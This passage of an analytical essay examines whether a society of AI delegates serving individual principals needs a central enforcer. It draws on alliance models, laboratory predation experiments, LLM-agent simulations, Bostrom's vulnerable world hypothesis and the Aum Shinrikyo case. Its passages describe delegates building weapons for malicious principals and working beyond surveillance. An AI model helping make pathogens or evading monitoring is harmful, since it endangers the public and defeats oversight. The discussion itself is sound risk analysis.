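Political scientists have approached the same problem through alliances. Niou and Ordeshook (1990), in *Stability in Anarchic International Systems*, model states that each want as much as they can get of a single resource, which also determines who wins a war. No outside power enforces their agreements. *Balance of Power and System Stability*, a review of this work, gives the models' standard for stability, which is that every state in an anarchic system can guarantee its own survival.

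A three-party example shows how a weak party can survive without an enforcer. Suppose A holds 40 percent of the resource, B holds 35 and C holds 25, and the larger side always wins. A and B could destroy C. But C can stay independent by giving 15 of its 25 points to B, which brings B to exactly half and leaves C with 10. B could have gained more by fighting only if A had let it take more than half, which would have endangered A. A also has good reason to leave C alone, because if B gained anything more from C's destruction, B would be strong enough to defeat A next.

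A holds back only because it worries about what would happen to it later. Niou and Ordeshook (1986), in *A Theory of the Balance of Power in International Systems*, therefore assume that leaders limit their pursuit of resources to keep their countries alive. A leader willing to trade his country's survival for a last victory would make the arrangement unstable. The resource must also be divisible, so that C can hand over just enough, and everyone must be able to see how much everyone else has.

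Niou and Ordeshook claim only that anarchy is stable in at least one possible world. In the working-paper version, *Conflict and Stability in Anarchic International Systems*, they liken that world to the frictionless planes of physics. The result still refutes the claim that anarchy among armed equals must logically collapse. Wagner (1986), in *The Theory of Games and the Balance of Power*, reaches a similar conclusion for systems of two to five actors, even when one actor's gain is always another's loss.

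The balance of power that protects C among five states would not protect one person among billions. When one of five equal states falls, a fifth of the world's power changes hands, and the other three cannot ignore it. The death of one person among eight billion leaves the balance as it was. Her neighbors may care about her and may fear that they are next, but they don't have the stake in her survival that the other states have in C's. To be protected in the same way, she would need to belong to a group large enough that its loss would shift the balance. Even that wouldn't help against a weapon whose power doesn't depend on its owner's resources, since an attacker with almost none could then destroy a party that holds half of the world's.

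### Producers and predators in the laboratory

These models assume that people calculate well and know that everyone else does too. Experiments can show what happens without that assumption. In work that Duffy and Kim describe, Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith (1998) had pairs of subjects divide their endowments between production and taking from each other. Production fell when the experimenters made taking more effective. Under some conditions the poorer member of a pair also caught up somewhat with the richer one, which is consistent with the narrowing gap at low *m*.

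Duffy and Kim (2003), in *Anarchy in the Laboratory (and the Role of the State)*, used larger groups. Ten students at the University of Pittsburgh played 30 rounds, each choosing every round to be a producer or a predator, under the neutral labels "Type B" and "Type A". Producers divided their time between making goods and defending them. Predators made nothing and took goods from the producers. A number *θ* set how effective predation was against defense. With *θ* at 3.4 and the choices available to the students, the theory predicted that seven of the ten would become predators and that producers would spend 70 percent of their time on defense.

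In other sessions an eleventh student, chosen at random, acted as a government. At the start of each round this student announced how much time all producers had to spend on defense, and they had no choice but to comply. The student received whatever a producer earned. Here the theory predicted 80 percent defense and no predators at all. Duffy and Kim ran three sessions of each kind, with these averages over the last ten rounds:

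| | Predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Predators, no government | 7 of 10 | 7.5 of 10 |
| Time on defense, no government | 70% | 56% |
| Predators, with government | 0 of 10 | 0.6 of 10 |
| Time on defense, with government | 80% | 79% |

Results under anarchy were mostly close to the prediction, but one of the three sessions went badly. In its last ten rounds, an average of 8.5 of the ten students were predators, and the producers spent only 29 percent of their time on defense. Twice during that session all ten students chose to be predators, so there was nothing to steal and everyone earned zero, a breakdown that Hirshleifer calls amorphy. Three sessions are too few to tell how often this would happen.

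The government made people much better off. At the predicted outcomes, a round of anarchy paid 60 cents to each predator and 41 cents to each producer, while a round under government paid everyone $1.20. By the same formula, each would have earned $6 if nobody had stolen or needed defense. The three students who played the government noticed this gap, and each tried lowering the requirement from 80 to 70 percent in the hope that the others would go on producing. But the others had kept the peace only because theft was unprofitable, and each time between four and eight of the ten turned to predation.

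Duffy and Kim take the result as support for the state, but their government is not a central enforcer, because it never catches, stops or punishes a predator. It solves a problem among the producers, who each defend too little because protection depends on the average effort of the whole group. A mandatory security standard for everyone's delegate would be a closer parallel than a police force.

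This solution also takes much more of people's time as attack becomes easier. To make predation unprofitable, the government has to require slightly more than *θ*/(1 + *θ*) of everyone's time, which is 91 percent at *θ* = 10 and 99 percent at *θ* = 100. An authority that could identify and stop the predators might keep the peace while taking far less of everyone's time, and that is the better argument for an enforcer when weapons favor offense.

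The experiment also makes it easy for the government to behave well, because its pay rises and falls with that of the producers and it can't take bribes, favor its friends or refuse to leave office. Duffy and Kim suggest a further test in which the government only recommends a level of defense. That would help separate the two jobs that Michael Taylor's readings of Hobbes give the sovereign, reassuring people and threatening them.

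Experiments with students playing for about a dollar a round can show how people respond when stealing is profitable, and that groups often fail to coordinate even when coordinating would benefit everyone. Superintelligent delegates would presumably coordinate better, and might avoid the breakdown that occurred in one session. But students who lost a round played another a few minutes later, and most improved with practice, whereas the victims of an engineered pandemic might not get another chance. Small stakes also bring out few of the motives that worry Hobbes most. Nobody at Pittsburgh was afraid of dying, and a student who wanted to harm the others could cost them a few dollars at most.

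### Language models in a state of nature

Simulations with AI agents can include violence and starvation, since nobody really suffers them. *Artificial Leviathan* (Dai et al., 2024) gave agents built on a language model psychological drives and put them in a simulated world where they could farm, trade or rob one another to get the food they needed to survive. They fought freely at first, but over time they submitted to a single agent as sovereign and the society became peaceful, much as Hobbes had described.

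The match is less impressive than it looks. Language models learn from text that includes *Leviathan* and centuries of commentary on it, so a poor agent surrounded by robbers may be continuing a familiar story. The designers also chose the agents' drives and available actions, and a world in which agents can rob and submit but have few other ways to organize is likely to produce a ruler. The simulation shows that a sovereign can emerge from such agents' choices, but not that they needed one.

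Agents without a sovereign have done poorly in related tests. In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti and colleagues (2024) had groups of language-model agents share a resource, such as a fish stock, that would run out if they took too much. The agents could talk, but nobody could force them to keep to a limit. Even the best model kept the resource going in fewer than 54 percent of runs. The study tested overuse rather than attack, so it bears more on cooperation without enforcement than on war.

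Better reasoning may not solve the problem. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, let agents choose between a group whose members could punish each other and one without punishment, and then decide how much to contribute to a common fund. Some conventional models kept cooperation high, but models trained to reason at length before answering, such as OpenAI's o1, tended to contribute less. These models are much weaker than the best models of 2026, and a superintelligent agent might see further ahead than o1 did, but the finding is evidence against the idea that smarter agents will automatically cooperate.

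All three studies measure how a model behaves when it follows its trained habits or a short character description. The results are weak evidence of how it would act for a principal, because a generous model could be ordered to win and a selfish one might cooperate well for a principal who wanted peace. A more useful simulation would give the agents instructions from many real people, including some who are frightened and a few who are malicious, and would let one successful attack end the game for everybody.

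## Bostrom's argument from a vulnerable world

The economists' models describe people who fight in order to prosper. Nick Bostrom's argument also covers people who would cause mass death even if they lost everything by doing so. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, gray balls are moderately harmful ones or mixed blessings, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Humanity hasn't drawn a black ball yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck, because nobody has been especially careful about what to invent and nobody can undo an invention.

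### The hypothesis

According to the vulnerable world hypothesis, if technology keeps developing, people will eventually be able to do things that will almost certainly devastate civilization, unless the world moves far enough out of what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features:

1. **Limited preventive policing.** States can't watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to break the law, even when more than 99 percent of the population strongly opposes the act.
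2. **Limited global governance.** No reliable mechanism exists for solving global coordination problems, particularly when countries' vital security interests are at stake.
3. **Diverse motives.** Many people and states act largely out of self-interest, and a few actors, the apocalyptic residual, would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom counts an event as devastation if it is at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's people, or a drop in world GDP of more than 50 percent lasting over a decade. With eight billion people alive, 15 percent is 1.2 billion deaths. As a share of population, that is more than double the combined toll of the two world wars and the Spanish flu. He sets the threshold below extinction because he is asking what disaster would be bad enough to outweigh reasonable objections to mass surveillance and world government.

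"Semi-anarchic" also covers more than scholars of international relations mean by anarchy, because Bostrom includes states' imperfect control over their own citizens. Every well-run country forbids murder, and some people commit it anyway. Societies can survive that failure rate as long as a typical murderer kills only one person.

A society of delegates without an enforcer would have all three features. It is harder to say whether it would also have the technology, a question Bostrom approaches by considering how one episode in history could have gone differently.

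### Easy nukes

In 1933, the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction after reading that Ernest Rutherford had dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from the atom as "moonshine". A nuclear bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if Szilard had discovered that a bomb needed only a battery and a piece of metal between two sheets of glass.

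Bostrom imagines that Szilard discovers an easy way to make a nuclear bomb, and argues that he could not have kept it secret for long. To persuade other physicists to stop publishing, Szilard would have had to tell them why, and an inventive student would eventually have worked it out anyway. If the American government had closed the physics departments, the expelled students would have tried to guess the reason. After the first cities were destroyed, governments might have confiscated glass and batteries, but people would have hidden some of them. Bostrom's optimistic version ends with abandoned cities, no electricity, paid informants and on-the-spot execution for possessing forbidden materials. In the pessimistic version, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody can build another bomb.

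In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2023) shows that the difficulty of building a nuclear bomb has little to do with the energy it releases. A one-kiloton explosion releases about as much energy as $50,000 worth of electricity at wholesale prices. Most people can't build a bomb because the material is hard to make, and that protection lasts only until someone finds an easier way. Nielsen argues that an easy method could exist even if it has never occurred in nature, because chance has produced very few of the possible arrangements of matter. Someone who understands the science can search where the danger is likely to be, and a research delegate would be very good at that kind of search.

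### Four kinds of vulnerability

Bostrom sorts vulnerabilities by what brings the disaster about. The cases in the last column apply his definitions to delegates.

| Type | What devastates civilization | A case among delegates |
|---|---|---|
| Type-1, "easy nukes" | A technology so destructive and easy to use that the apocalyptic residual is enough | A few principals tell their delegates to make a pandemic virus |
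| Type-2a, "safe first strike" | Powerful actors who can cause devastation and have an incentive to do it | Principals attack because whoever strikes first is likely to survive |
| Type-2b, "worse global warming" | Slight damage by a great many actors, each of whom gains from it | Billions of delegates save their principals money with a process that pollutes a little |
| Type-0, "surprising strangelets" | A hidden danger in a technology that people adopt in good faith | Delegates run a physics experiment that all of them wrongly consider safe |

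Whether a weapon creates a Type-1 vulnerability depends on how easy it is to make and how much it destroys. Bostrom imagines a weapon that takes five semi-skilled people a year to make. Most cities would probably survive if it were a single small nuclear bomb, but he expects civilization to last only a few years if it were a germ that can kill billions from one release. Delegates could supply both the skill and the labor, so one person could make such a weapon by giving an instruction.

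Bostrom's first-strike case mainly concerns governments. Strategists believe that the Cold War became more stable once both superpowers had forces, such as missile submarines, that could survive a surprise attack and retaliate. If submarines had been easy to track and missile launches hard to detect, the side that struck first might have escaped nearly unharmed. With delegates, every principal could be a powerful actor in Bostrom's sense, and billions of people could come to fear each other as the two governments did.

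Delegates would help most with harms that build up gradually. The agents in Krier's example charge trucks for diesel fumes, and similar bargains could cover other pollution if somebody enforces them.

An enforcer would do little about hidden accidents. Bostrom models these on Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test in 1954. Its designers expected a yield of 6 megatons but got 15 because they wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not contribute. Before the first atomic explosion, in 1945, scientists calculated that it would not ignite the atmosphere, and a similar mistake in that calculation could have killed everyone. Bostrom counts a disaster as Type-0 only if the people involved would have gone ahead even with perfect coordination. An enforcer with the same information would therefore probably have approved the experiment too.

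### Ruling out milder remedies

The hypothesis predicts devastation only if technology keeps developing and the default condition persists. People could therefore avoid this by changing any of four things: technology, motives, policing or global governance. Bostrom argues that changing the first two would not be enough.

Giving up technology altogether would mean stopping invention nearly everywhere, which Bostrom considers unrealistic and so harmful that it would itself be a catastrophe. He favors holding back particularly dangerous research, such as using lasers to enrich uranium, and speeding up protective research so that it comes first. This can gain time, but it doesn't solve the problem if protection is much harder to develop than the weapon, or if attackers keep their advantage however far technology advances.

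Changing people's motives is a poor defense against weapons that one person can use, because a single person whose motives don't change may be enough to cause disaster. Bostrom thinks that halving the apocalyptic residual might reduce the risk from such weapons by only 5 or 10 percent. Nobody knows whether it would take one attacker or many thousands to devastate civilization, and halving the number of potential attackers helps only if the number required lies between the old total and the new one.

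Bostrom is more hopeful about changing the motives of states, because only a few states matter. A first-strike advantage would be much less alarming between countries that trust each other as Finland and Sweden do. In a society of delegates, however, billions of people would have to trust each other that much.

People also find small private gains hard to resist. Suppose an action saves each person who takes it a fraction of their income, but civilization collapses if half the world takes it. Bostrom guesses that a saving of less than 1 percent might be enough to tempt half of humanity. If people became so altruistic that it took 2 percent, the change would prevent disaster only if the saving was between 1 and 2 percent.

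Bostrom then considers narrower measures. Censorship can't stop people from rediscovering a secret, and delegates would give every curious person the means to rediscover it. Restricting materials works for plutonium but not for glass and batteries, so Zuckerberg's hope of stopping biological weapons this way depends on the ingredients being scarce. Deterrence fails against people who would accept any punishment, even if the police were certain to catch them. Risk assessment helps only if someone acts on the result.

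These arguments show that none of the milder measures works against every possible black ball, but each could be enough against a particular one. Bostrom recommends several of them for biology, including background checks on laboratory staff and having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order. The case for going further depends on how much people are willing to give up for protection against weapons that nobody has yet imagined.

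### Why he wants both policing and governance

Preventive policing and global governance each cover a threat that the other misses. Police who can stop any citizen can't stop their own government from striking another state first. Such police may make that government more dangerous, since the bloodiest wars between states depended on efficient taxation, conscription and propaganda. An authority over governments can't stop a person with a vial of germs if the local police don't know about her.

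Some threats require both preventive policing and global governance. If one release of a germ could kill billions, a country that refused to monitor its citizens, even out of respect for their privacy, would endanger every other country. Somebody would have to compel it to monitor them. Bostrom says that, for the purposes of his hypothesis, a dominant superpower could do this as well as a world government could.

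Delegates would make these two tasks harder to separate. A principal with the destructive power of a state would have to be policed like a lone attacker and bound by treaty like a state, so one enforcer might have to do both jobs.

### The High-tech Panopticon

Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" to show what intensive policing could look like. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" (a deliberately Orwellian name) around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in several directions. The tag uploads encrypted video and sound, and AI classifies the wearer's hand movements and the objects nearby. If something looks suspicious, the feed goes to an officer, who can ask the wearer for an explanation or send the police or a drone. Software blurs intimate body parts and can conceal names and faces until they are needed for an investigation. People may take the tag off only in areas that other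 sensors cover.

He calculates that if the system cost around US$140 per person per year, monitoring the whole world would take less than 1 percent of world GDP. For eight billion people, the total would be $1.12 trillion a year, so the claim holds if world GDP is above $112 trillion. He suggests that cheaper cameras and computing might make the $140 price possible, but he doesn't estimate what the parts would cost. At that price, he thinks the savings on ordinary crime might cover the expense.

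Delegates would defeat this design. Bostrom says the authorities wouldn't need to break encryption, because they could see what people typed and what appeared on their screens. But a principal could give her delegate one short instruction and leave it to work for months in a distant data center, where a camera around her neck couldn't record what it did. An enforcer would have to monitor the delegate's own computation, using AI good enough to recognize what a superintelligence was building.

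Bostrom also doubts that anyone could build such a system after the danger became obvious. A laboratory might publish a result one week, and the next week a blogger might explain how to use it to kill millions of people. He therefore considers building the system in advance and leaving it mostly unused, although he concedes that this would make oppression more likely.

Bostrom concludes only that the vulnerable world hypothesis gives a reason to strengthen surveillance and world government, and that the strength of this reason is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. He leaves open whether it is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He says almost nothing about the dangers of surveillance and world government because he regards them as well known, and he doesn't judge whether the benefits outweigh them.

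### Whether the urn contains a black ball

In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2018), the economist Robin Hanson doubts that the world is becoming more vulnerable. He has seen no data series showing that small groups become more destructive over time, whether with guns, germs or computers. He quotes the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that a person working alone can't kill more people than someone could 2,000 years ago. He also quotes the researcher Anders Sandberg, who found no strong trend in the damage small actors do. By Sandberg's reckoning, nuclear weapons are about as lethal per dollar as AK-47 rifles, but the heavier weapons need big support teams.

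This is a good reply to anyone who says the trend is already under way, but it is much less reassuring about delegates, because a delegate could replace the support team.

Hanson also warns against basing policy on extreme and unlikely cases. If a small chance of easy nukes is a reason for more government, a small chance of permanent tyranny is a reason against it, and the two are very hard to compare. This objection is stronger, because Bostrom describes the first danger in detail and mostly sets the second aside.

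Nielsen takes the hypothesis seriously but doubts that anyone can test it in the usual way. Even a catastrophe would not show that the catastrophe had been nearly inevitable. People fall back on intuitions from their own fields, and he thinks those who know how often simple rules produce surprising effects are right to be wary. He imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sands of magnesium, where fire is practically unknown. Its inhabitants would find the idea of a blaze that consumes everything absurd until they learned enough chemistry to start one. (Nielsen hasn't done the detailed calculations to confirm that such a fire would spread.)

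He adds that how dangerous a technology is depends on its surroundings. Fire does less harm where people have firefighters and fire-retardant materials, and whether a germ causes a pandemic depends partly on people's immune systems. The same weapon could therefore be a black ball in one society of delegates but manageable in another.

Other critics object to the urn metaphor itself. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković argues that inventions don't arrive at random. Engineers develop each technology from neighboring ones, so researchers could map what is possible, locate the black balls and leave them in the urn. Superintelligent delegates would make such a map far easier to produce, but also more dangerous, because a principal who wanted a black ball could use it to find one. Bostrom notes that risk assessment can spread dangerous information.

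Ćirković also points out that the apocalyptic residual is not a fixed group of people. He borrows an example from Cixin Liu's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, in which a scientist turns against humanity after Red Guards beat her father to death. If oppression creates such people, heavy surveillance could create more of the people it is meant to stop. The mechanism is plausible, but a novel is weak evidence for it. If Bostrom is right that halving the residual would reduce the risk only slightly, doubling it should increase the risk only modestly.

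In *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, Maxwell Tabarrok accepts for the sake of argument that the urn contains black balls, but argues that some white balls are antidotes to them. Vaccines, for example, could make an engineered virus harmless. If every black ball has an antidote, he says, people should draw as many balls at once as they can, because the antidote may then come out along with the black ball.

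But drawing several balls at once may help only a little. Suppose an urn holds 100 balls, including one black ball and its antidote. If people draw one ball at a time, the black ball comes out before the antidote half the time. If they draw ten at a time, the two come out together 1 time in 11, so the black ball still comes out first about 45 percent of the time. Tabarrok also wants faster drawing, to shorten the wait for the antidote, which would help if civilization could survive for a while without it.

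Commenters on the Effective Altruism Forum objected to *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* on the grounds that discovering a defense is different from deploying it. Protection may have to work everywhere, all the time, against a weapon that an attacker may need to use only once. Tabarrok replied that he counts something as an antidote only if it is cheap and powerful enough to counter the weapon. With that definition his conclusion still follows, but it is much harder to believe that every black ball has an antidote.

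One reader also pointed out that if protective equipment could save civilization from a technology, the technology would not be a black ball, because a black ball causes devastation by default. This is a fair reading of Bostrom, but it weakens his argument. If the term covers only weapons that overcome every available defense, then almost by definition people would need to stop the attackers in advance. The remaining dispute is whether any such weapon is possible.

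### Whether delegates could police each other

Preventive policing could work without giving a single office control of all the cameras. Bostrom suggests that several independent parties might each have to give permission before the system could operate, and might each see only the information they needed. He also mentions crowdsourcing. When AI flags a video, 100 random citizens would watch an anonymized copy, and the authorities would get the original if at least 10 voted to investigate. Nielsen is encouraged that past surveillance systems rarely divided the work among people with different motives, because this leaves obvious room for improvement. But he thinks surveillance tends toward monopoly much more naturally than computing does.

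Personal delegates could do much of the monitoring. Every principal has an interest in knowing whether a neighbor is making a pathogen, but many would be tempted to leave the work to others, as the producers at Pittsburgh left defense to each other. Bostrom's voting rule would make a plot hard to hide, because the plotters would need at least 91 of the 100 reviewers to side with them.

False alarms would be a bigger problem. If each reviewer independently flags innocent videos 5 percent of the time, about 3 percent of the innocent videos reviewed would go to the authorities. Delegates might make fewer mistakes than people, but they would vote as their principals wished, so ten people with a grudge could send investigators to a business rival or an unpopular neighbor.

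Watching is also easier to share than interception. If one principal refuses to let anyone inspect her delegate's work, her neighbors can't tell whether she simply values her privacy. They could refuse to trade with her, much as Hobbes's alliances would exclude the Fool. This might persuade someone who needed their goods, but it would not stop someone who already had everything she needed to make a weapon.

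Somebody would then have to enter her laboratory or shut down her delegate before she finished. If each neighbor decided alone whether to do so, she might mistake a search for an attack and fight back. If the neighbors instead agreed on rules and pooled enough strength to stop anyone, they would have created a central enforcer, with its power divided among many members.

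## Malicious and reckless principals

A faithful delegate would serve a murderer as expertly as it serves a doctor, and would also carry out the orders of a well-meaning fool. So the amount of policing a society of delegates needs depends partly on how many principals would give a disastrous order and what might stop them.

### Malice and carelessness

Most malicious people have something to lose. An extortionist wants to live to spend the money, and a poisoner usually hopes not to be caught, so the threat of prison or retaliation can deter them. Even terrorists mostly need the world to continue. Torres (2016), in *Who would destroy the world?*, points out that destroying humanity would not have let the Irish Republican Army reclaim Northern Ireland or the Islamic State rule the Middle East.

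No threat would deter the people in Bostrom's apocalyptic residual. Torres suggests several candidates, including believers who think the world must end to be saved, environmentalists who want to rescue the biosphere from people, and the sort of person who commits a school shooting expecting to die. They need not all want extinction. *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists* distinguishes four aims: killing a large part of humanity, destroying civilization, starting an apocalyptic war, and causing human extinction. The less ambitious aims are still disastrous, since a germ that killed 15 percent of humanity would meet Bostrom's definition of devastation.

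Reckless principals mean no harm. One might release an engineered insect to get rid of a pest, or tell her delegate to skip a safety test because she is in a hurry. There are far more such people than malicious ones, because nearly everyone is careless sometimes and very few people want to kill strangers. The threat of punishment for a disaster has little effect on reckless principals because they don't expect to cause one. A government can punish the careless act itself, as it does with drunk driving, but only if somebody notices the act before it goes wrong.

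Torres sees no connection between good character and avoiding mistakes, so kinder people would not necessarily be safer. But studies link higher intelligence to fewer accidents, which suggests that superintelligent delegates would make few mistakes of their own, though they would still carry out their principals' mistakes.

### How small the chances have to be

Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million is undeterrable. At one in a million, a population of 8 billion includes 8,000 such people. Suppose each makes one attempt a year to cause a catastrophe. The yearly chance that any of them succeeds stays within 1 percent only if each attempt has at most about a 1.3 in a million chance of success, because (1 − *p*)⁸⁰⁰⁰ has to be at least 0.99. Even at 1 percent a year, the chance of at least one success in a century is 63 percent.

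One attempt a year may be too many. If each of these people made only one attempt in 40 years, there would be 200 attempts a year. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) gives much lower estimates for one kind of attack, in which a person working alone makes a virus to start an epidemic. It estimates that about 0.3 in a million people with doctorates in laboratory biology would try this in a given year, falling to 0.01 in a million for people with the least relevant training. The lowest rate, applied to everyone on earth, gives 80 attempts a year.

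| Assumption | Attempts a year | Highest chance per attempt that keeps the yearly risk at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| One undeterrable person in a million, one attempt a year each | 8,000 | 1.3 in a million |
| The same people, one attempt in 40 years each | 200 | 1 in 20,000 |
| Righetti's lowest rate, applied to everyone | 80 | 1 in 8,000 |

The assumptions differ by a factor of a hundred, but even the most lenient requires 7,999 of every 8,000 attempts to fail. Amateurs' attempts might fail that often, but those by superintelligent delegates would not unless a defense worked almost perfectly or someone stopped them.

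Any delegate could cause a catastrophic accident. If each of 8 billion delegates has a one in ten billion chance of causing one each year, the expected number is 0.8 a year, and the chance of at least one is about 55 percent. Holding that chance to 1 percent would require a rate of about 1.3 in a trillion per delegate per year. Even a small group makes an accident likely if its members are less careful. In Torres's example, 500 people each have a 1 percent chance per decade of pushing a doomsday button by mistake, and the chance that at least one of them does so within ten years is 99 percent.

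### How long civilization would last

The physician John Sotos used the same arithmetic to explain why astronomers have found no other civilizations. In his model, described by Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, *E* is the number of people, groups or states able to end civilization, and *P* is the chance per year that any one of them does so, whether on purpose or by accident. The chance that civilization survives *y* years is

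(1 − *P*)^(*Ey*)

and the median survival time is about 0.7/(*E* × *P*) years.

Sotos puts *E*, the number of people who could end civilization, at about 2 today: the leaders of the United States and Russia. To see how far biotechnology could raise it, he counted the scientists who had published on genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015. Nearly 180,000 had written at least five papers. If 10,000 people could end civilization and each had a one-in-ten-million chance per year of doing so, the risk would reach 1 percent in ten years.

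Delegates could raise *E* to 8 billion. A median survival time of 1,000 years would then require *P* to be below about one in 11 trillion. If the accidents in the previous calculation were bad enough to end civilization, the median survival time would be about ten months.

Sotos describes an earlier model by Cooper (2013) that seems more hopeful. In it, humanity lasts 8,000 years on average, even though each of ten billion people has a one-in-ten-million chance per year of releasing a germ that kills half of humanity. At that rate, there would be about a thousand attacks in the first year. Humanity presumably survives for so long only as a small remnant, with too few people to include many attackers.

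These results depend on assumptions that Sotos acknowledges, including that people act independently. But attackers may imitate each other, and Bostrom expects that one spectacular attack would give other people the idea. Delegates from the same company may also share a flaw. If the accidents in the earlier example came in bursts of 80, the average would still be 0.8 a year, but a burst would come only once a century. That would be safer if a single accident ends civilization, because the other 79 can't add to the harm, and more dangerous if civilization could recover from one accident at a time but not from 80 at once.

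Sotos also gives everyone the same *P*. He argues that this makes his forecasts too optimistic, because one person who is certain to attack can end civilization even if everyone else is harmless. He is right about differences between people, but ignoring uncertainty about the overall level of risk makes forecasts too pessimistic. If the yearly risk is equally likely to be 2 percent or 0.02 percent, the chance of surviving a century is 56 percent. If it is known to be the average of the two, the chance is 36 percent.

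The last assumption is that the rates never change. If *E* grows by 1 percent a year, a median survival time of 600 years shrinks to about 190. Falling risk matters even more, since a yearly risk that starts at 1 percent and shrinks by a twentieth every year gives only an 18 percent chance that the disaster ever happens. Sotos doubts that the danger would fade like this, because each defense might work against only one of a long series of weapons. His model is useful for estimating how quickly small risks add up across many people, but its forecasts for later centuries depend on rates that nobody can know.

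### When well-meaning people disagree

Some reckless principals will think carefully about what they are doing and still be wrong. In 1859 an Australian landowner, Thomas Austin, released a dozen or two European rabbits so that he could hunt them, expecting them to do little harm. Many other people could have introduced rabbits, but only one had to decide it was a good idea. The rabbits' descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

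*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) uses this case to illustrate a general problem. Suppose several people want only what is best for everyone, and any of them can take some action alone. Each estimates the action's value and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. The decision then rests with whoever is most optimistic, and the more people there are, the more likely it is that one of them has badly overestimated the value.

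In their numerical example, the action's true value is −1, where 1 is the standard deviation of each person's error. A single person wrongly goes ahead 16 percent of the time. With four people the chance that somebody does is about 50 percent, and with ten it is 82 percent. If the same formula applied to 8 billion principals, somebody would almost certainly take an action with a true value of −6. The chance would fall to about 1 percent only at −7. (The exact figures shouldn't be trusted this far out, because real errors may not follow a bell curve.)

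People can reduce the problem by being more cautious when others could also act. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how much more cautious to be when the values of possible actions vary around zero. With two people, the best rule is for each to act only if their estimate of an action's value is above 0.54, and with four people the threshold is 1. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a LessWrong post, argues that agents who allow for their own fallibility largely escape the curse.

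Delegates would be very good at working out the right threshold for acting, comparing their estimates with those of other delegates, and telling a principal that nearly everyone else thought her plan was dangerous. This would probably prevent most well-meaning disasters, but not one caused by a principal who believed that she alone saw the truth, because her delegate would obey her anyway.

A critical post, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history doesn't clearly support deferring to the group. Lone dissenters have sometimes been right, and a society that stopped all of them would lose a great deal. This is a good objection to applying the principle to ordinary inventions, which people can abandon if they turn out badly. The objection is much weaker for a self-spreading organism, which people may be unable to recall.

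### Aum Shinrikyo

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo is the best-documented case of a private group that wanted to kill on a huge scale and had the money to try. Danzig, Sageman and Leighton's *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011) is the main study of the cult's weapons. Philipp Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* draws on that study's interviews with members, some of them on death row.

Aum began as a Tokyo yoga studio in the mid-1980s and had about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, first taught that his followers could avert the apocalypse, then that they alone would survive it, and finally that they should bring it about. The turning point seems to have been the 1990 parliamentary election, in which the cult spent millions of dollars and won very few votes.

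That year, members drove around spraying a liquid that they hoped contained botulinum toxin. Their targets included Japan's parliament, an airport and two American naval bases. Nobody is known to have become ill, not even a member who had fallen into a production tank. In 1993 they tried anthrax, again without harming anyone, probably because they had only a vaccine strain. On March 20, 1995, the cult's members released a chemical weapon, the nerve agent sarin, on the Tokyo subway, killing thirteen people and injuring more than 5,500, according to Zanders in *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*.

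Aum had scientists, but its head of biological weapons had trained in virology and had little practical experience with bacteria. CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) quotes Danzig explaining that growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel", while a trained chemist can follow a recipe. A delegate with robotic equipment could supply the skill that Aum lacked. It could also replace the ordinary members who staffed the cult's factories, many of whom probably didn't know what they were making. An attacker with a delegate would then need no human helpers, any of whom might refuse or talk to the police.

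The police did little to hinder Aum. They collected samples in 1993 after neighbors complained of a foul smell from the anthrax experiments, but nobody tested the samples until after the subway attack. An enforcer can't intercept threats that it observes but doesn't understand.

### Whether attackers lack skill or will

Attacks like Aum Shinrikyo's are very rare. If that is because would-be attackers have lacked skill, delegates will remove the obstacle. But if it is because almost nobody has wanted to attack, giving everyone a delegate might change little.

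People have used Aum's failures to support both views. According to a 2022 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, pessimists can point to the cult's motives and to the few missteps that prevented a catastrophe. But Bleek thinks that even with the right bacteria, Aum would have struggled to grow them, to avoid infecting its own members and to spread them effectively. A 2026 article in CTC Sentinel, a journal on terrorism, likewise stresses that Aum failed to build a true weapon of mass destruction despite having real scientific knowledge and plenty of money.

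The case for lack of will starts with how few groups have tried. Bleek counts only two known private efforts to make and spread airborne biological weapons or anthrax, one by Aum and one behind the anthrax letters sent to American journalists and politicians in 2001. A writer for War on the Rocks suggests that terrorist groups may never have been "that interested or capable". But people seldom attempt what they think they can't do, so there could also be few attempts because groups lack the skill.

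Cost may explain much of why bioterrorism is rare. RANE's *Bioterrorism* (2007) compares Aum's program, which took years and cost millions of dollars, with the Madrid train bombings of 2004, which killed 191 people for a few thousand dollars. Someone who wants to kill and is choosing between these methods will choose bombs, but we can infer little from that about what the same person would do if a delegate could make a pathogen for less than the price of a bomb.

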